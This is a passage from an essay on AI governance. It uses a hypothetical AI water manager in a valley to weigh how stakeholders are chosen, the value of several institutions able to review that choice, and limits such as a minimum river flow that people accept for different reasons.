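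She could reduce this danger by making it harder to remove a party than to add one. But if new parties could easily get votes, people would have a reason to found sham clubs. A better rule might make it easy to get a party's interests considered but hard to get it a vote. Anyone could then ask the manager's designers to take the herons into account, but nobody could gain votes by claiming to represent them.

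Another safeguard is to let several institutions reopen the list. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, call for AI systems that keep adapting under many legitimate centres of oversight, so that no single institution becomes a "moral chokepoint". In the valley, a court, a fisheries agency and a residents' council could each demand a review, so the townspeople could appeal to one of them if the farmers shut them out. Someone must still decide which institutions are legitimate, so the regress remains, but one group's initial mistake would be less likely to become permanent.

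The engineer can also look for limits that people accept for different reasons, since people can adopt such limits without first settling who counts. Suppose the manager must always leave a minimum flow in the river. Townspeople might support this because they love the wetland, and animal advocates because fish would otherwise suffocate. Someone who believes that ecosystems have interests would probably agree, and so might a farmer who worries about next year's supply.

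Yudkowsky similarly thinks a system should need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future. This makes sense when waiting keeps options open, as with the groundwater, which the valley can still pump next year. But refusing water in a drought can kill an orchard that took twenty years to grow, so a rule that favours inaction isn't neutral either.

Only the people the engineer thought to ask have agreed on a limit. If nobody spoke for the village downstream, the minimum flow may be too low to reach it. She can lower that risk by publishing the list and the limits before the manager starts work, and by accepting objections from people outside the valley.
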